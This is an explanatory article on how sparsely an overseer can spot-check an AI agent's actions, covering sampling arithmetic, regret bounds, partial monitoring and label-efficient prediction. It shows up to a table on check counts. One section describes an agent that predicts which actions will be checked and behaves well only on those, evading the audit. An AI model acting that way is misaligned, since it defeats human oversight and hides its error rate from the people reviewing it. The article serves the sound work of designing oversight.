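# How rarely an overseer can check an AI agent before its behavior drifts: regret bounds, sampling rates and audit schedules

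## The problem: an overseer who sees only some of what an agent does

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to do things like edit files, run programs, send messages and place orders. Whoever deploys one usually wants a person or program to review its work. Spot-checking is an old way to do this with little effort. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, and an overseer can likewise review only some of an agent's actions. Deciding how few checks are enough is partly a mathematical problem, and two bodies of theory help with it. Online learning theory studies how to make a series of decisions while learning from whatever feedback arrives. The theory of inspections covers cases where the inspected party knows about the inspections and acts accordingly.

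Checking everything an agent does is rarely practical for long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Each call is a single use of a tool by a model. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. The figure was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

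People asked to approve every action don't necessarily check each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt had been replaced with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figure may not carry over to working engineers, because the testers were not guarding their own projects and Anthropic was arguing for an automated reviewer. Still, ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of its prompts. For dangerous commands, a reviewer who stops 13.6% is about as effective as a perfect check on one action in seven. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents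 makes this worse, and that long use of them wears down the skills an overseer needs.

Suppose an agent performs T = 1,000,000 actions, about as many as in Anthropic's sample. T is the horizon, the number of actions over which performance counts. Each action is either acceptable or bad. A check is one review that reveals which, and we assume for now that it is always right. The overseer, who may be a person, a team or another program, can make m checks, so the check rate is q = m/T, or 1% if m = 10,000. The simplest way to choose which actions to check is to give each one an independent 1% chance of being checked.

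### The arithmetic of random checks

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's actions is bad and the overseer checks each action with probability q. An action is then both bad and checked with probability pq, so the overseer waits 1/(pq) actions on average to catch a bad one. If one action in a thousand is bad and q is 1%, the average wait is 1/(0.001 × 0.01) = 100,000 actions. One time in twenty, the wait exceeds 300,000 actions, nearly a third of the run.

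By that first catch, the agent has taken an average of 1/q = 100 bad actions, including the one caught. This average doesn't depend on the bad rate p. A rarer fault takes longer to find, but in a long enough run the overseer still misses an average of 99 bad actions first.

If the bad rate is p, the probability that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An overseer who wants to say with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a thousand is bad therefore needs about 3,000 clean checks. If 10,000 checks all come back clean, the overseer can say with the same confidence that the bad rate is below 3/10,000, which still allows about 300 bad actions in a million. In a paper on rare drug reactions, Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly warn that after no reactions among n patients, three among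 the next n would be quite possible.

| Bad rate p | Bad actions in 1,000,000 | Average wait for the first catch, q = 1% | Chance of catching none in the whole run | Clean checks needed to put the rate below p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 actions | practically zero | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 actions | 0.004% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000,000 actions | 37% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10,000,000 actions | 90% | 300,000 |

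With 10,000 checks, the overseer can rule out a bad-action rate of 0.1% but not one of 0.01%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a bad action does. Anthropic's researchers judged 0.8% of the tool calls in their sample irreversible. At that rate, 8,000 actions in the running example would be irreversible, and finding a bad one afterwards would not undo it.

All of this holds only while p stays constant. Suppose the agent makes no errors for 900,000 actions and then, after an update to its model, gets one action in a hundred wrong. The overseer has about 9,000 clean checks and a 95% bound of 0.033%, but the true rate is now thirty times that. This is an example of drift, which is a change over time in how the agent behaves relative to its intended goal, whatever the cause. The overseer catches the first error an average of 10,000 actions after the change, and may well dismiss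 it as one failure in 9,000 if they pool all the checks. Research on tracking and change detection studies how to discount old evidence and how soon a few checks can reveal a change.

The arithmetic also doesn't cover what the overseer should do after finding a problem. An overseer who catches one bad deletion could block all deletions, but most deletions are fine, and blocking them does harm too. Choosing well between such policies with little evidence requires a way to measure how well each one performs.

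### Regret, worked by hand

The score in online learning theory is regret. Each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1. Here the overseer loses 1 for approving a bad action or for blocking an acceptable one, and 0 otherwise. (A real overseer would probably weigh the two mistakes differently.) Alongside the overseer stands a set of N reference rules, fixed ways of deciding that the literature calls "experts". Regret is the overseer's total loss minus the total loss of the best reference rule, picked in hindsight:

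regret = Σₜ ℓ(Iₜ, yₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(i, yₜ)

where Iₜ is the overseer's decision in round t, yₜ is the truth about the action, i runs over the reference rules and ℓ is the loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook, explain why the comparison is there. They assume nothing about how the sequence of outcomes arises, and without such an assumption there is no obvious baseline for good performance, so they supply one.

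Here are five rounds with three reference rules. The numbers are losses.

| Round | The agent proposes to | Truth | Overseer | Approve all | Block all | Block deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit a file | acceptable | approves: 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | delete a database table | bad | approves: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | run the tests | acceptable | blocks: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | delete a temporary file | acceptable | blocks: 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
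| 5 | delete the only backup | bad | blocks: 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best rule in hindsight is to block deletions, with a loss of 1. The overseer lost 3, so the regret is 2.

Suppose the overseer had checked only rounds 2 and 4. Each of the three rules makes one mistake on those rounds, so the overseer has no grounds for preferring any of them, but regret is still measured over all five rounds.

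An overseer can have low regret and still make many mistakes. If the best reference rule gets 30,000 of the million actions wrong, an overseer with zero regret also gets 30,000 wrong. Regret can also be negative, because an overseer who switches rules at the right moments can make fewer mistakes than any fixed rule.

Regret is easiest to limit when the overseer checks every action and one of the N rules is perfect. The overseer follows the majority of the rules that have not yet erred. Each mistake by that majority eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, so the overseer makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 rules. When no rule is perfect, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that an overseer who checks everything and randomizes can still hold expected regret over T actions to √((T ln N)/2). For 1,000 rules and a million actions, that is about 1,860, or less than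 0.2% of the actions. The bound holds for any sequence of good and bad actions. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) say in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* that a player is learning when regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per action shrinks toward zero.

That is the benchmark for full checking, and three branches of the theory describe what happens when the overseer checks less. Partial monitoring classifies kinds of feedback by how fast the unavoidable regret grows. Label-efficient prediction limits the number of checks, and with m checks the expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N/m). Apple tasting covers an overseer who learns whether a decision was right only for one kind of decision, like a grocer who tastes the apples he throws away but not the ones he ships.

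### Who is doing the learning

These bounds apply to whoever is learning, and in the oversight of an AI agent that could be either of two parties.

One option is to treat the overseer as the learner. The overseer updates its rule for approving actions as checks come in, and that rule is compared with other approval policies. The agent only supplies the sequence of actions. This is the safer way to apply the theory, because an overseer can run a textbook algorithm exactly as written and so obtain its guarantee.

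The other is the agent, if its developers train it on the checked cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. If the agent is the learner, the reference rules are ways of behaving that it could have learned, and a regret bound limits how many more errors it makes than the best of them. That is closer to what most people want from oversight. But the bound holds only if training does as well as the algorithm in the theorem, and the theorems cover particular update rules, not the training of large neural networks in general.

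Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. To argue that a system trained this way is safe to deploy, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also relies on the claims that training has come close to the global equilibrium of the debate game and that the error rate in deployment "will not drift past" a set level. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that training on live cases yields only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur even if both claims hold. If the developers never feed the checks back into training, the agent does not learn from them, and only the overseer's regret can be bounded.

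### When the agent reacts

Everything so far is easiest to interpret when the agent's behavior is oblivious, meaning that it does not depend on when past or future checks occur. In the textbook version, the whole sequence of outcomes is fixed before the first round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider this reasonable for weather forecasting, since the forecast does not change the weather, but not for the stock market. Oblivious behavior can still drift. An agent that gets worse every month because its tasks are changing is oblivious as long as the checks don't contribute to the decline.

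An adaptive agent's behavior changes in response to past checks or to what the agent can predict about future ones. The agent doesn't have to be scheming. It is adaptive if it keeps its reviewers' comments in a memory file, or if its developers retrain it on the checked cases.

The sampling arithmetic can fail if the agent adapts to the checks. If the agent can tell which 10,000 actions the overseer will check, it can behave well on those, and the clean results are then compatible with any error rate on the other 990,000.

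The damage to regret is less obvious. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, a bound that holds against an oblivious opponent also holds against one that reacts. But the quantity it bounds no longer measures what an overseer cares about. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows this with a construction that can be restated for an overseer. The agent responds only to the overseer's first decision, which itself carries no loss. If the overseer approves, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the overseer does, and if the overseer blocks, every later round has a loss of 0. An overseer who opens with a fair coin toss loses about 500,000 on average over the million rounds, while one who blocks at the start loses nothing. Yet the coin-tossing overseer's regret is zero, because no rule would have done better in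 the rounds as they actually unfolded.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent of this kind. Arora and colleagues propose using policy regret instead, which compares the overseer's loss with the loss under a reference rule if that rule had been in force from the first round and the agent had reacted to it. In the example, policy regret is about 500,000, as it should be. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an agent with unlimited memory. If the agent responds only to the last few decisions, the overseer can turn a regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3) by holding each decision for a block of rounds. For a million actions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

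Policy regret still takes the agent's reactions as given. It doesn't model the incentives behind them, which are what the agent gains from a bad action and what it loses if the overseer catches it. Inspection games model those incentives, and the overseer and agent each choose based on what the other is likely to do.

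## What kind of feedback makes learning possible: partial monitoring

An overseer who never finds out whether the actions they approved were acceptable can't get better at approving them, whatever the agent's incentives are. Partial monitoring is the branch of online learning theory that studies learners who suffer losses without necessarily seeing them. Its central theorem sorts these problems into four classes. The class of an overseer's problem depends on how much loss a check adds and whether the check comes in time to stop the action.

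### A game in two tables

Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, describe a repeated game between a learner and an opponent. Two tables define it. Each has a row for every decision open to the learner and a column for every outcome the opponent can choose. The loss matrix L gives the cost of each decision under each outcome, and the feedback matrix Φ gives what the learner then observes. Both players know the tables in advance. In each round the opponent picks an outcome, the learner picks a decision, and the learner sees only the matching entry of Φ. The outcome and the loss stay hidden. (The literature calls the learner's options "actions", but "decisions" keeps them apart from what the agent does.)

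For an overseer, the outcome is whether the agent's next action is acceptable or bad. Suppose there are three possible decisions. The overseer can approve the action unseen, which costs M if it is bad. They can block it unseen, which costs 1 if it was acceptable. Or they can inspect it first, which costs c and reveals the truth, so that they then approve or block correctly. Here are the tables for M = 9 and c = 0.3, where a bad action does nine times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one:

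| Decision | Loss if acceptable | Loss if bad | Overseer observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unseen | 0 | 9 | nothing |
| Block unseen | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Inspect first | 0.3 | 0.3 | the truth |

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses the same game with M = 1 as a simple model of a spam filter, which can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know", the last of which incurs a loss.

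Each decision's expected loss can be plotted as a straight line against p, the fraction of the agent's actions that are bad. Approving has an expected loss of 9p, which rises from 0 to 9 as p goes from 0 to 1. Blocking has an expected loss of 1 − p, which falls from 1 to 0, and inspecting has a constant loss of 0.3. The best decision at any p is the one with the lowest line, so approving is best when p is below 1/30 (about 3.3%), inspecting is best from there up to 70%, and blocking is best above that.

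These three stretches are the cells of the game. The cell of a decision is the set of outcome mixes for which no other decision has a lower expected loss. Two decisions are neighbors if their cells share a border. Inspecting is a neighbor of both approving and blocking, but those two are not neighbors of each other, because the cell for inspecting lies between theirs. With three outcomes (say acceptable, bad but reversible, and irreversible), the line becomes a triangle with one outcome at each corner, and the cells become regions of the triangle. Two decisions are then neighbors only if their cells share an edge, not just a single point.

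Neighbors matter because the learner can find the best decision by comparing neighbors only. As Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) explain in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, a decision that isn't the best always has a neighbor that does better. The learner doesn't even need to know the losses, only the differences between them. Two decisions a and b are globally observable if some function w satisfies

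L(a, x) − L(b, x) = Σⱼ w(j, Φ(j, x)) for every outcome x

where j runs over all the learner's decisions. In words, the learner can work out the difference between a and b by weighting and adding up observations, possibly from other decisions. Two neighbors are locally observable if observations from a and b alone are enough. A game is globally or locally observable if all its pairs of neighbors are.

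In the example, the loss from approving is 0.3 lower than the loss from inspecting if the action is acceptable and 8.7 higher if it is bad. If the overseer inspects one action in ten at random, they can estimate the average difference by multiplying each observed difference by ten. They record −3 for each inspected action that was acceptable, 87 for each inspected action that was bad, and 0 for every action they didn't inspect. The average of these numbers approaches the true difference in expected loss, although the overseer saw only a tenth of the outcomes. This standard method is called importance weighting. The estimate gets noisier as inspections get rarer, because it then depends on fewer, larger numbers. The pair is locally observable because inspecting is itself one of the two decisions being compared.

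### The four classes

The minimax regret of a game is the expected regret of the best possible algorithm against the worst possible sequence of outcomes, with the single decisions as the reference rules. Every game with finitely many decisions and outcomes falls into one of these classes:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Order for a million actions, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | one decision is best under every outcome | 0 | 0 |
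| Easy | locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

No finite game falls between these classes, so none has a minimax regret of order T^0.6, for example. Antos and colleagues assume an oblivious opponent, meaning one that can't see the learner's decisions, so the classes describe oversight of an agent that can't see the overseer's decisions.

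*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the theorem in plain terms: a game is easy if the learner incurs little extra loss to get information, hard if the extra loss is large, and hopeless if no information is available. This is roughly right, but the extra loss matters most near the border between two cells, where the neighboring decisions are closest in expected loss. At a bad rate of 3.3%, approving and inspecting both have an expected loss of 0.3, so an overseer who inspects to compare them incurs no extra loss. At a bad rate of 1%, the expected loss from inspecting is 0.21 higher than from approving, but that difference is large enough to detect with fewer inspections. In a hard game, the learner has to use a third decision to compare two neighbors, and at the border that decision is worse than either by a fixed amount.

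The theorem took almost twenty years to complete. Aldo Rustichini began the subject in 1999 with a less demanding kind of regret, which measures the learner against what the feedback allows. In 2001 Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer showed that every finite game is either hopeless or has regret of at most order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz lowered the exponent to 2/3 in 2006. They also found a game in which no algorithm does better, and asked which games allow faster learning.

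Antos and colleagues answered this for almost all games with two outcomes, which is the kind an overseer plays when each action is either acceptable or bad. Their test, which is easy to apply by hand, takes the decisions that are best at some rate of bad actions and orders them by that rate. The game is trivial if one decision is best at every rate, and easy if no two consecutive decisions are both uninformative. Otherwise, it is hard if any decision reveals the outcome, even one that is never worth choosing except for that information, and hopeless if none does.

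Bartók, Dávid Pál and Szepesvári extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes in 2011, for outcomes drawn at random, and Dean Foster and Alexander Rakhlin soon did the same for adversarial ones. These results left out "degenerate" games, where some decision can tie for best but is never the only best one. Lattimore and Szepesvári classified those games in 2018 and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) then removed a leftover logarithmic factor from the bound for easy games.

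### When an inspection is worth its price

Approving and blocking cost the same when Mp = 1 − p, which happens at p = 1/(1+M). Both then have an expected loss of M/(1+M). That is the highest point of the lower of the two lines, so inspecting is the best decision for some bad rate only if

c < M/(1+M).

For M = 9, the lines for approving and blocking cross at a bad rate of 10%, where both have an expected loss of 0.9. Inspecting has a loss of 0.3, far below that, so it lies between approving and blocking in the order of decisions. Because this separates the two uninformative decisions, approve and block, the game is easy and regret grows like √T.

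The threshold also follows from comparing inspection with random choice. An overseer who can't inspect can still hedge by approving one action in ten at random and blocking the other nine, which gives an expected loss of 0.9 per action whether the action is acceptable or bad. If the loss from inspecting is smaller, the overseer should inspect rather than randomize between approving and blocking. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, build an algorithm around this idea and illustrate it with the M = 1 game, which they call costly matching pennies. A standard learning algorithm that is unsure between the two blind decisions will often randomize between them. Theirs moves that probability to the revealing decision, which both lowers the expected loss and gains information. In their example, with c = 1/4, it never gives both blind decisions positive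 probability at the same time.

Now suppose an inspection has a loss of 1.5, because it takes an engineer an hour and holds up the work. Inspecting is then never the best decision, and approving and blocking become neighbors, with equal expected loss at a bad rate of 10%. Approving is better by 0.1 per action if the true rate is 9%, and blocking is better by the same amount if it is 11%. Neither decision reveals anything, so the overseer can tell these cases apart only by inspecting, which loses about 0.6 more than either blind decision. This makes the game hard. Lattimore and Szepesvári use a pair of cases like this to prove the lower bound for all hard games, and T^(2/3) regret is the best balance between the losses from inspecting and from guessing wrong.

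Bartók and colleagues point out that an overseer who inspects until it is clear whether approving or blocking is better may never stop. If the bad rate is exactly 10%, the two are equally good, so the overseer keeps inspecting and regret grows in proportion to T. Their algorithm avoids this by capping how often it uses a decision purely for information.

When c is exactly M/(1+M), inspecting ties with the other two decisions at a single bad rate and is worse everywhere else. Antos and colleagues could say only that the regret of such a game lies between √T and T^(2/3). The 2018 classification puts it in the easy class. In the spam game, where M = 1 and the threshold is 1/2, Lattimore and Szepesvári give regret of order √T (up to logarithmic factors) when 0 < c ≤ 1/2, and T^(2/3) when c > 1/2. The same holds for other values of M, because at the threshold an inspection has the same expected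 loss as the blind coin toss, and observations from a tied decision of this kind count as local under the theorem.

The threshold is always below 1. It is 0.99 when a bad action causes a loss of 99, and 0.999 when the loss is 999. So however dangerous the agent's mistakes are, the game stays in the hard class if inspecting an action causes a greater loss than wrongly blocking an acceptable one, because when mistakes are very dangerous the overseer can just block everything. When M is small, the threshold is close to M.

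If inspection is impossible, the game is hopeless, because the overseer can't distinguish an agent whose actions are all acceptable from one whose actions are all bad. Over a million actions, no blind strategy can guarantee a regret below 900,000, and the coin toss achieves that. Someone who clicks through permission prompts and never learns what happened afterward is in this position. In practice, some bad actions become obvious without inspection, as when a database disappears. If all of them did, approving an action would reveal whether it was bad, and the game would be a version of apple tasting, in the √T class.

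An easy game can still require many checks. If 10% of the agent's actions are bad, the best single decision is to inspect, and an overseer with low regret will inspect nearly everything, for a total loss of about 300,000. If 1% are bad, the best decision is to approve, and each inspection adds 0.21 to the regret. A regret of 1,000 then allows at most about 4,800 inspections in a million actions, a check rate below 0.5%. The game's class describes how much regret the overseer incurs in finding out which of these situations they are in.

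### Checks that intercept and checks that only inform

The inspection in this game happens before the agent's action takes effect, but many real checks happen afterwards, when someone reads the logs. Suppose the overseer approves an action and then audits it, at a loss of c, to learn whether it was bad. The total loss is c if the action was acceptable and M + c if it was bad. Both losses are higher than those from approving without an audit, so this audit is never the best decision, whatever the bad rate. The same is true of auditing a blocked action. Approving and blocking are therefore neighbors, and because neither reveals anything, the game is hard.

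This is true for any loss above zero. An audit with a loss of 0.001 gives regret of order T^(2/3), while an inspection with a loss of 0.89 gives regret of order √T. A problem can therefore be "easy" even when the action that provides information has a large loss. The inspection's loss is almost 900 times the audit's, but inspecting is still the best action for some bad rates, so at those rates the information adds no regret, whereas an audit always adds some.

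Plenty of checks are in between, because a prompt audit may let the overseer undo part of the damage. Say a check averts a share r of the harm when an action turns out to be bad. Its loss is c for an acceptable action and c + (1 − r)M for a bad one. Comparing this with the other decisions at the point where approving and blocking tie, one finds that the check is worth choosing for its own sake only if

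c < rM/(1+M).

With r = 1 this is the condition for inspections, and with r = 0 no positive cost satisfies it. For M = 9, a check that averts half the harm gives an easy game if it costs less than 0.45, so a cost of 0.3 is low enough. If the check averts only a fifth of the harm, the limit falls to 0.18, and the same cost gives a hard game. An overseer who can make checks faster, so that more of the damage is still reversible, may therefore turn a hard game into an easy one without reducing the cost of the checks.

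| What the overseer can do (M = 9) | Class | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect before the action, free | Trivial | 0 |
| Inspect before the action, cost up to 0.9 | Easy | √T |
| Inspect before the action, cost above 0.9 | Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Audit afterwards, free | Easy | √T |
| Audit afterwards, any cost above 0 | Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Neither | Hopeless | T |

So a check that can stop a bad action is in a better class than one that only informs, provided c isn't too large. Audits are still well worth having where interception is impossible, because the overseer learns slowly from them and would otherwise learn nothing. A better class doesn't guarantee a lower loss over a given number of actions. Holding each action for inspection causes delay, which counts toward c, and over a million actions an audit with a very small c could easily result in a lower loss than an inspection with a large one.

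### What the classes leave out

The classification describes only how regret grows with T. The constant factor, which Lattimore and Szepesvári call "game-dependent and poorly understood", can matter more than the class.

For easy games without ties, the algorithm in *Exploration by Optimisation* has expected regret of at most 2mk^(3/2)√(3T ln k), where k is the number of decisions and m is the largest number of different observations that any one decision can produce. The overseer's game has k = 3 and m = 2, so the bound for a million actions would be about 37,700 if losses were between 0 and 1. Losses here go up to 9, which raises it to about 340,000. Inspecting every action requires no learning and gives a total loss of 300,000, and the bound improves on that only after about 1.3 million actions. The bound is probably loose for this game because it has to cover every easy game of this size.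 Still, "order √T" doesn't guarantee regret of about 1,000 over a million actions.

The number of decisions matters too. For 1,000 rules and a million actions, the regret bound under full checking was about 1,860. With bandit feedback, where the overseer sees only the loss of the rule they used, the best bound in *An Information-Theoretic Approach* is √(2kT), or about 44,700. The bandit bound is 24 times larger even though both games are easy.

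The theorem also needs a finite list of outcomes, but harm often comes in degrees. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, cite Lattimore's result that the four classes no longer suffice with infinitely many outcomes, because for every exponent between 1/2 and 1 there are games whose regret grows roughly as T to that power. The four classes return if losses and observations are linear functions of the outcome. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves this for random environments with finitely many decisions. Di Gennaro and colleagues obtain the same √T and T^(2/3) rates when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Their constants depend on how closely the observations align with the losses, which makes them easier to interpret than the constants for finite games.

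### Random and adversarial environments

Minimax regret applies to the worst sequence of outcomes, which an agent that isn't reacting to its overseer will seldom produce. Such an agent's mistakes may look more like random draws at a steady rate. An algorithm designed for random draws can do much better in that case, but it may fail badly if the rate shifts. The overseer usually doesn't know in advance which kind of agent they have.

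*Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2022) gives the first algorithms that handle both random and adversarial outcomes. If outcomes are random and the best decision beats the next best by a margin Δ, regret grows as (log T)²/Δ in easy games without ties and (log T)²/Δ² in hard ones. If outcomes are adversarial, the same algorithms still achieve √T and T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The paper also covers mostly random outcomes that an adversary has partly corrupted, which may be a fair model of a steady agent with occasional bad spells. For a million actions, (log T)² is about 190, much less than √T (1,000) or T^(2/3) (10,000). But large constants again outweigh this advantage. The bound for easy games contains a factor of m²k⁴, which is 324 in the overseer's game, and at a bad rate of 1% the whole expression comes to nearly three million.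 *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) also combines logarithmic regret with robustness to an adversary.

A hard game can also be easier than its class suggests. Bartók and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret of order √T in a hard game, up to logarithmic factors, if the mix of outcomes stays in a region where the difficult comparisons don't arise. It doesn't require this information in advance. For an overseer who can only audit, the difficult comparison arises when the agent's bad rate is near 10%, so the overseer incurs less regret when the rate is clearly above or below that. The result assumes that outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover drift.

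Real overseers also know something about an action before they decide, such as whether it is a deletion. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies games where the learner sees such a context first and competes with the best decision for each context. Regret in the easy and hard classes grows with the same exponents as it does without context. One example is a service that answers questions with a cheap language model and can pay to consult a stronger one. When it consults the stronger model, it learns whether the two agree and sends the better answer; otherwise it sends the cheap model's answer and never learns whether that answer was right. This game is in the easy class, and the consultation is a check that intercepts, since it happens before any answer is sent.

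Their method uses past feedback to estimate how likely each outcome is in a given context. In easy games, it is less likely to pick a decision the worse that decision is estimated to be compared with the best one. In hard games, it mostly picks the decision that looks best and explores in a small share of rounds. In tests on this routing task and on a simulated labeling game, the version for easy games beat several earlier methods. An overseer could use the same approach to inspect deletions often and file edits rarely. But Balagopalan and colleagues assume that the chance of each outcome in a given context never changes, which would be false for an agent whose deletions gradually get worse.

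## How many checks a given error level requires: label-efficient prediction

The four classes describe how regret grows over a long run. An overseer planning a review team more often starts from the number of checks the team can make. If it can review 10,000 of a million actions, how close will the overseer's decisions come to those of the best reference rule? Label-efficient prediction answers this by limiting the number of checks instead of counting each one as a loss. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for the true answer, here whether an action was acceptable or bad.)

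### When one rule is perfect

Helmbold and Panizza introduced the model in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (1997). In each round, N rules predict whether the agent's next action is acceptable or bad. The overseer sees the predictions, makes a decision, and then chooses whether to check. They assumed that one rule is always right and that the overseer knows this, but not which rule it is. They also didn't count a wrong decision as a mistake if the overseer checked that action, because someone who has asked for the answer may be able to wait for it before acting. Checks in their model therefore stop bad actions as well as inform the overseer.

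Under these assumptions, the overseer can avoid all mistakes by checking whenever the rules not yet proved wrong by a check disagree. But this may take N − 1 checks, because an opponent can make the rules dissent one at a time.

Suppose instead that the overseer follows the majority of the surviving rules and, when they disagree, checks with probability m/T. As under full checking, the overseer can catch the majority in an error at most log₂ N times. Before each of these catches, the overseer makes an average of T/m − 1 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

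(T/m − 1) log₂ N.

For 100 rules and 10,000 checks in a million actions, that is about 660. Halving the checks roughly doubles it.

Helmbold and Panizza also prove that an overseer who follows the majority and makes m checks on average can't guarantee fewer than 2T/(9m) mistakes, provided there are at least 3m rules. They divide the run into 3m equal stretches. In each stretch, a different rule predicts "bad" while all the others predict "acceptable". The perfect rule is picked at random from these 3m rules. With m checks spread over 3m stretches, the overseer has at most a one-in-three chance of checking during the stretch where the perfect rule predicts "bad". If the overseer doesn't check then, they approve all T/(3m) bad actions in that stretch.

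### Tossing a coin for each action

Real rules for judging an agent's actions all make errors. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied the same problem without a perfect rule, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the algorithm in their textbook:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1.
2. For each action, pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
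3. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability q = m/T. If it lands tails, don't check, and leave the weights alone.
4. If it lands heads, check the action. The result reveals the loss ℓ of every rule, including those the overseer didn't follow. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ/q), where η is a small number called the learning rate.

Dividing by q is importance weighting again. A rule's estimated loss is ℓ/q on a checked action and 0 on an unchecked one, so at a check rate of 1% each revealed error counts as 100 errors.

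For 100 rules and 10,000 checks in a million actions, the recommended learning rate is about 0.0003. A rule then loses about 3% of its weight for each error a check reveals, so its weight falls to half of another rule's when checks have revealed 23 more errors for it than for the other rule.

The coin matters because an opponent who knew which actions the overseer would check could make those actions uninformative (see the later section on audit schedules). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a "lazy" version, in which the overseer keeps the same rule until the next check instead of picking a new one for every action. It has the same regret bound against an oblivious opponent.

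### Where the regret bound comes from

The proof follows the total weight of all the rules, W, which starts at N. Write L̃ᵢ for the estimated total loss of rule i, and ℓ̃ₜ for the average estimated loss in round t, with each rule counted according to its weight. Since the final total is at least the weight of any single rule,

ln(W_T/W₀) ≥ −ηL̃ᵢ − ln N.

The total also shrinks whenever the overseer's own estimated loss is high. Because e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, and no estimated loss exceeds 1/q,

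ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −ηℓ̃ₜ + (η²/2q)ℓ̃ₜ.

Adding up the second inequality over all rounds and comparing it with the first gives

Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ − L̃ᵢ ≤ (η/2q) Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ + (ln N)/η.

On average, the estimated losses equal the true ones, and the overseer's true loss is at most T. So

expected regret ≤ ηT/(2q) + (ln N)/η.

The first term is the loss from overreacting to noisy estimates, and it grows with the learning rate. The second is the loss from learning too slowly, and it shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(2q ln N/T), where the bound becomes √(2T ln N/q). Since q = m/T, this is the same as

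**expected regret ≤ T√(2 ln N/m).**

With 100 rules and 10,000 checks in a million actions, the regret bound is about 30,300, compared with about 1,520 for an overseer who checks every action. Checking only one action in a hundred raises the bound by a factor of ten (the square root of 100), and the remaining factor of about two comes from a looser proof.

### A number of checks that doesn't depend on the horizon

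Dividing the bound by T gives the average excess loss per action, √(2 ln N/m), which no longer contains T. To keep it below ε, the overseer needs

m = 2 ln N/ε²

checks, however long the run is. A pollster needs about the same number of respondents in a small country as in a large one for much the same reason.

With 100 rules and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 3,700 checks. That is 37% of the actions in a run of 10,000, 0.37% in a run of a million, and 0.037% in a run of ten million.

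| Excess loss per action, ε | 10 rules | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 1,000,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 460 | 920 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.02 | 11,500 | 23,000 | 34,500 | 69,000 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 276,000 |

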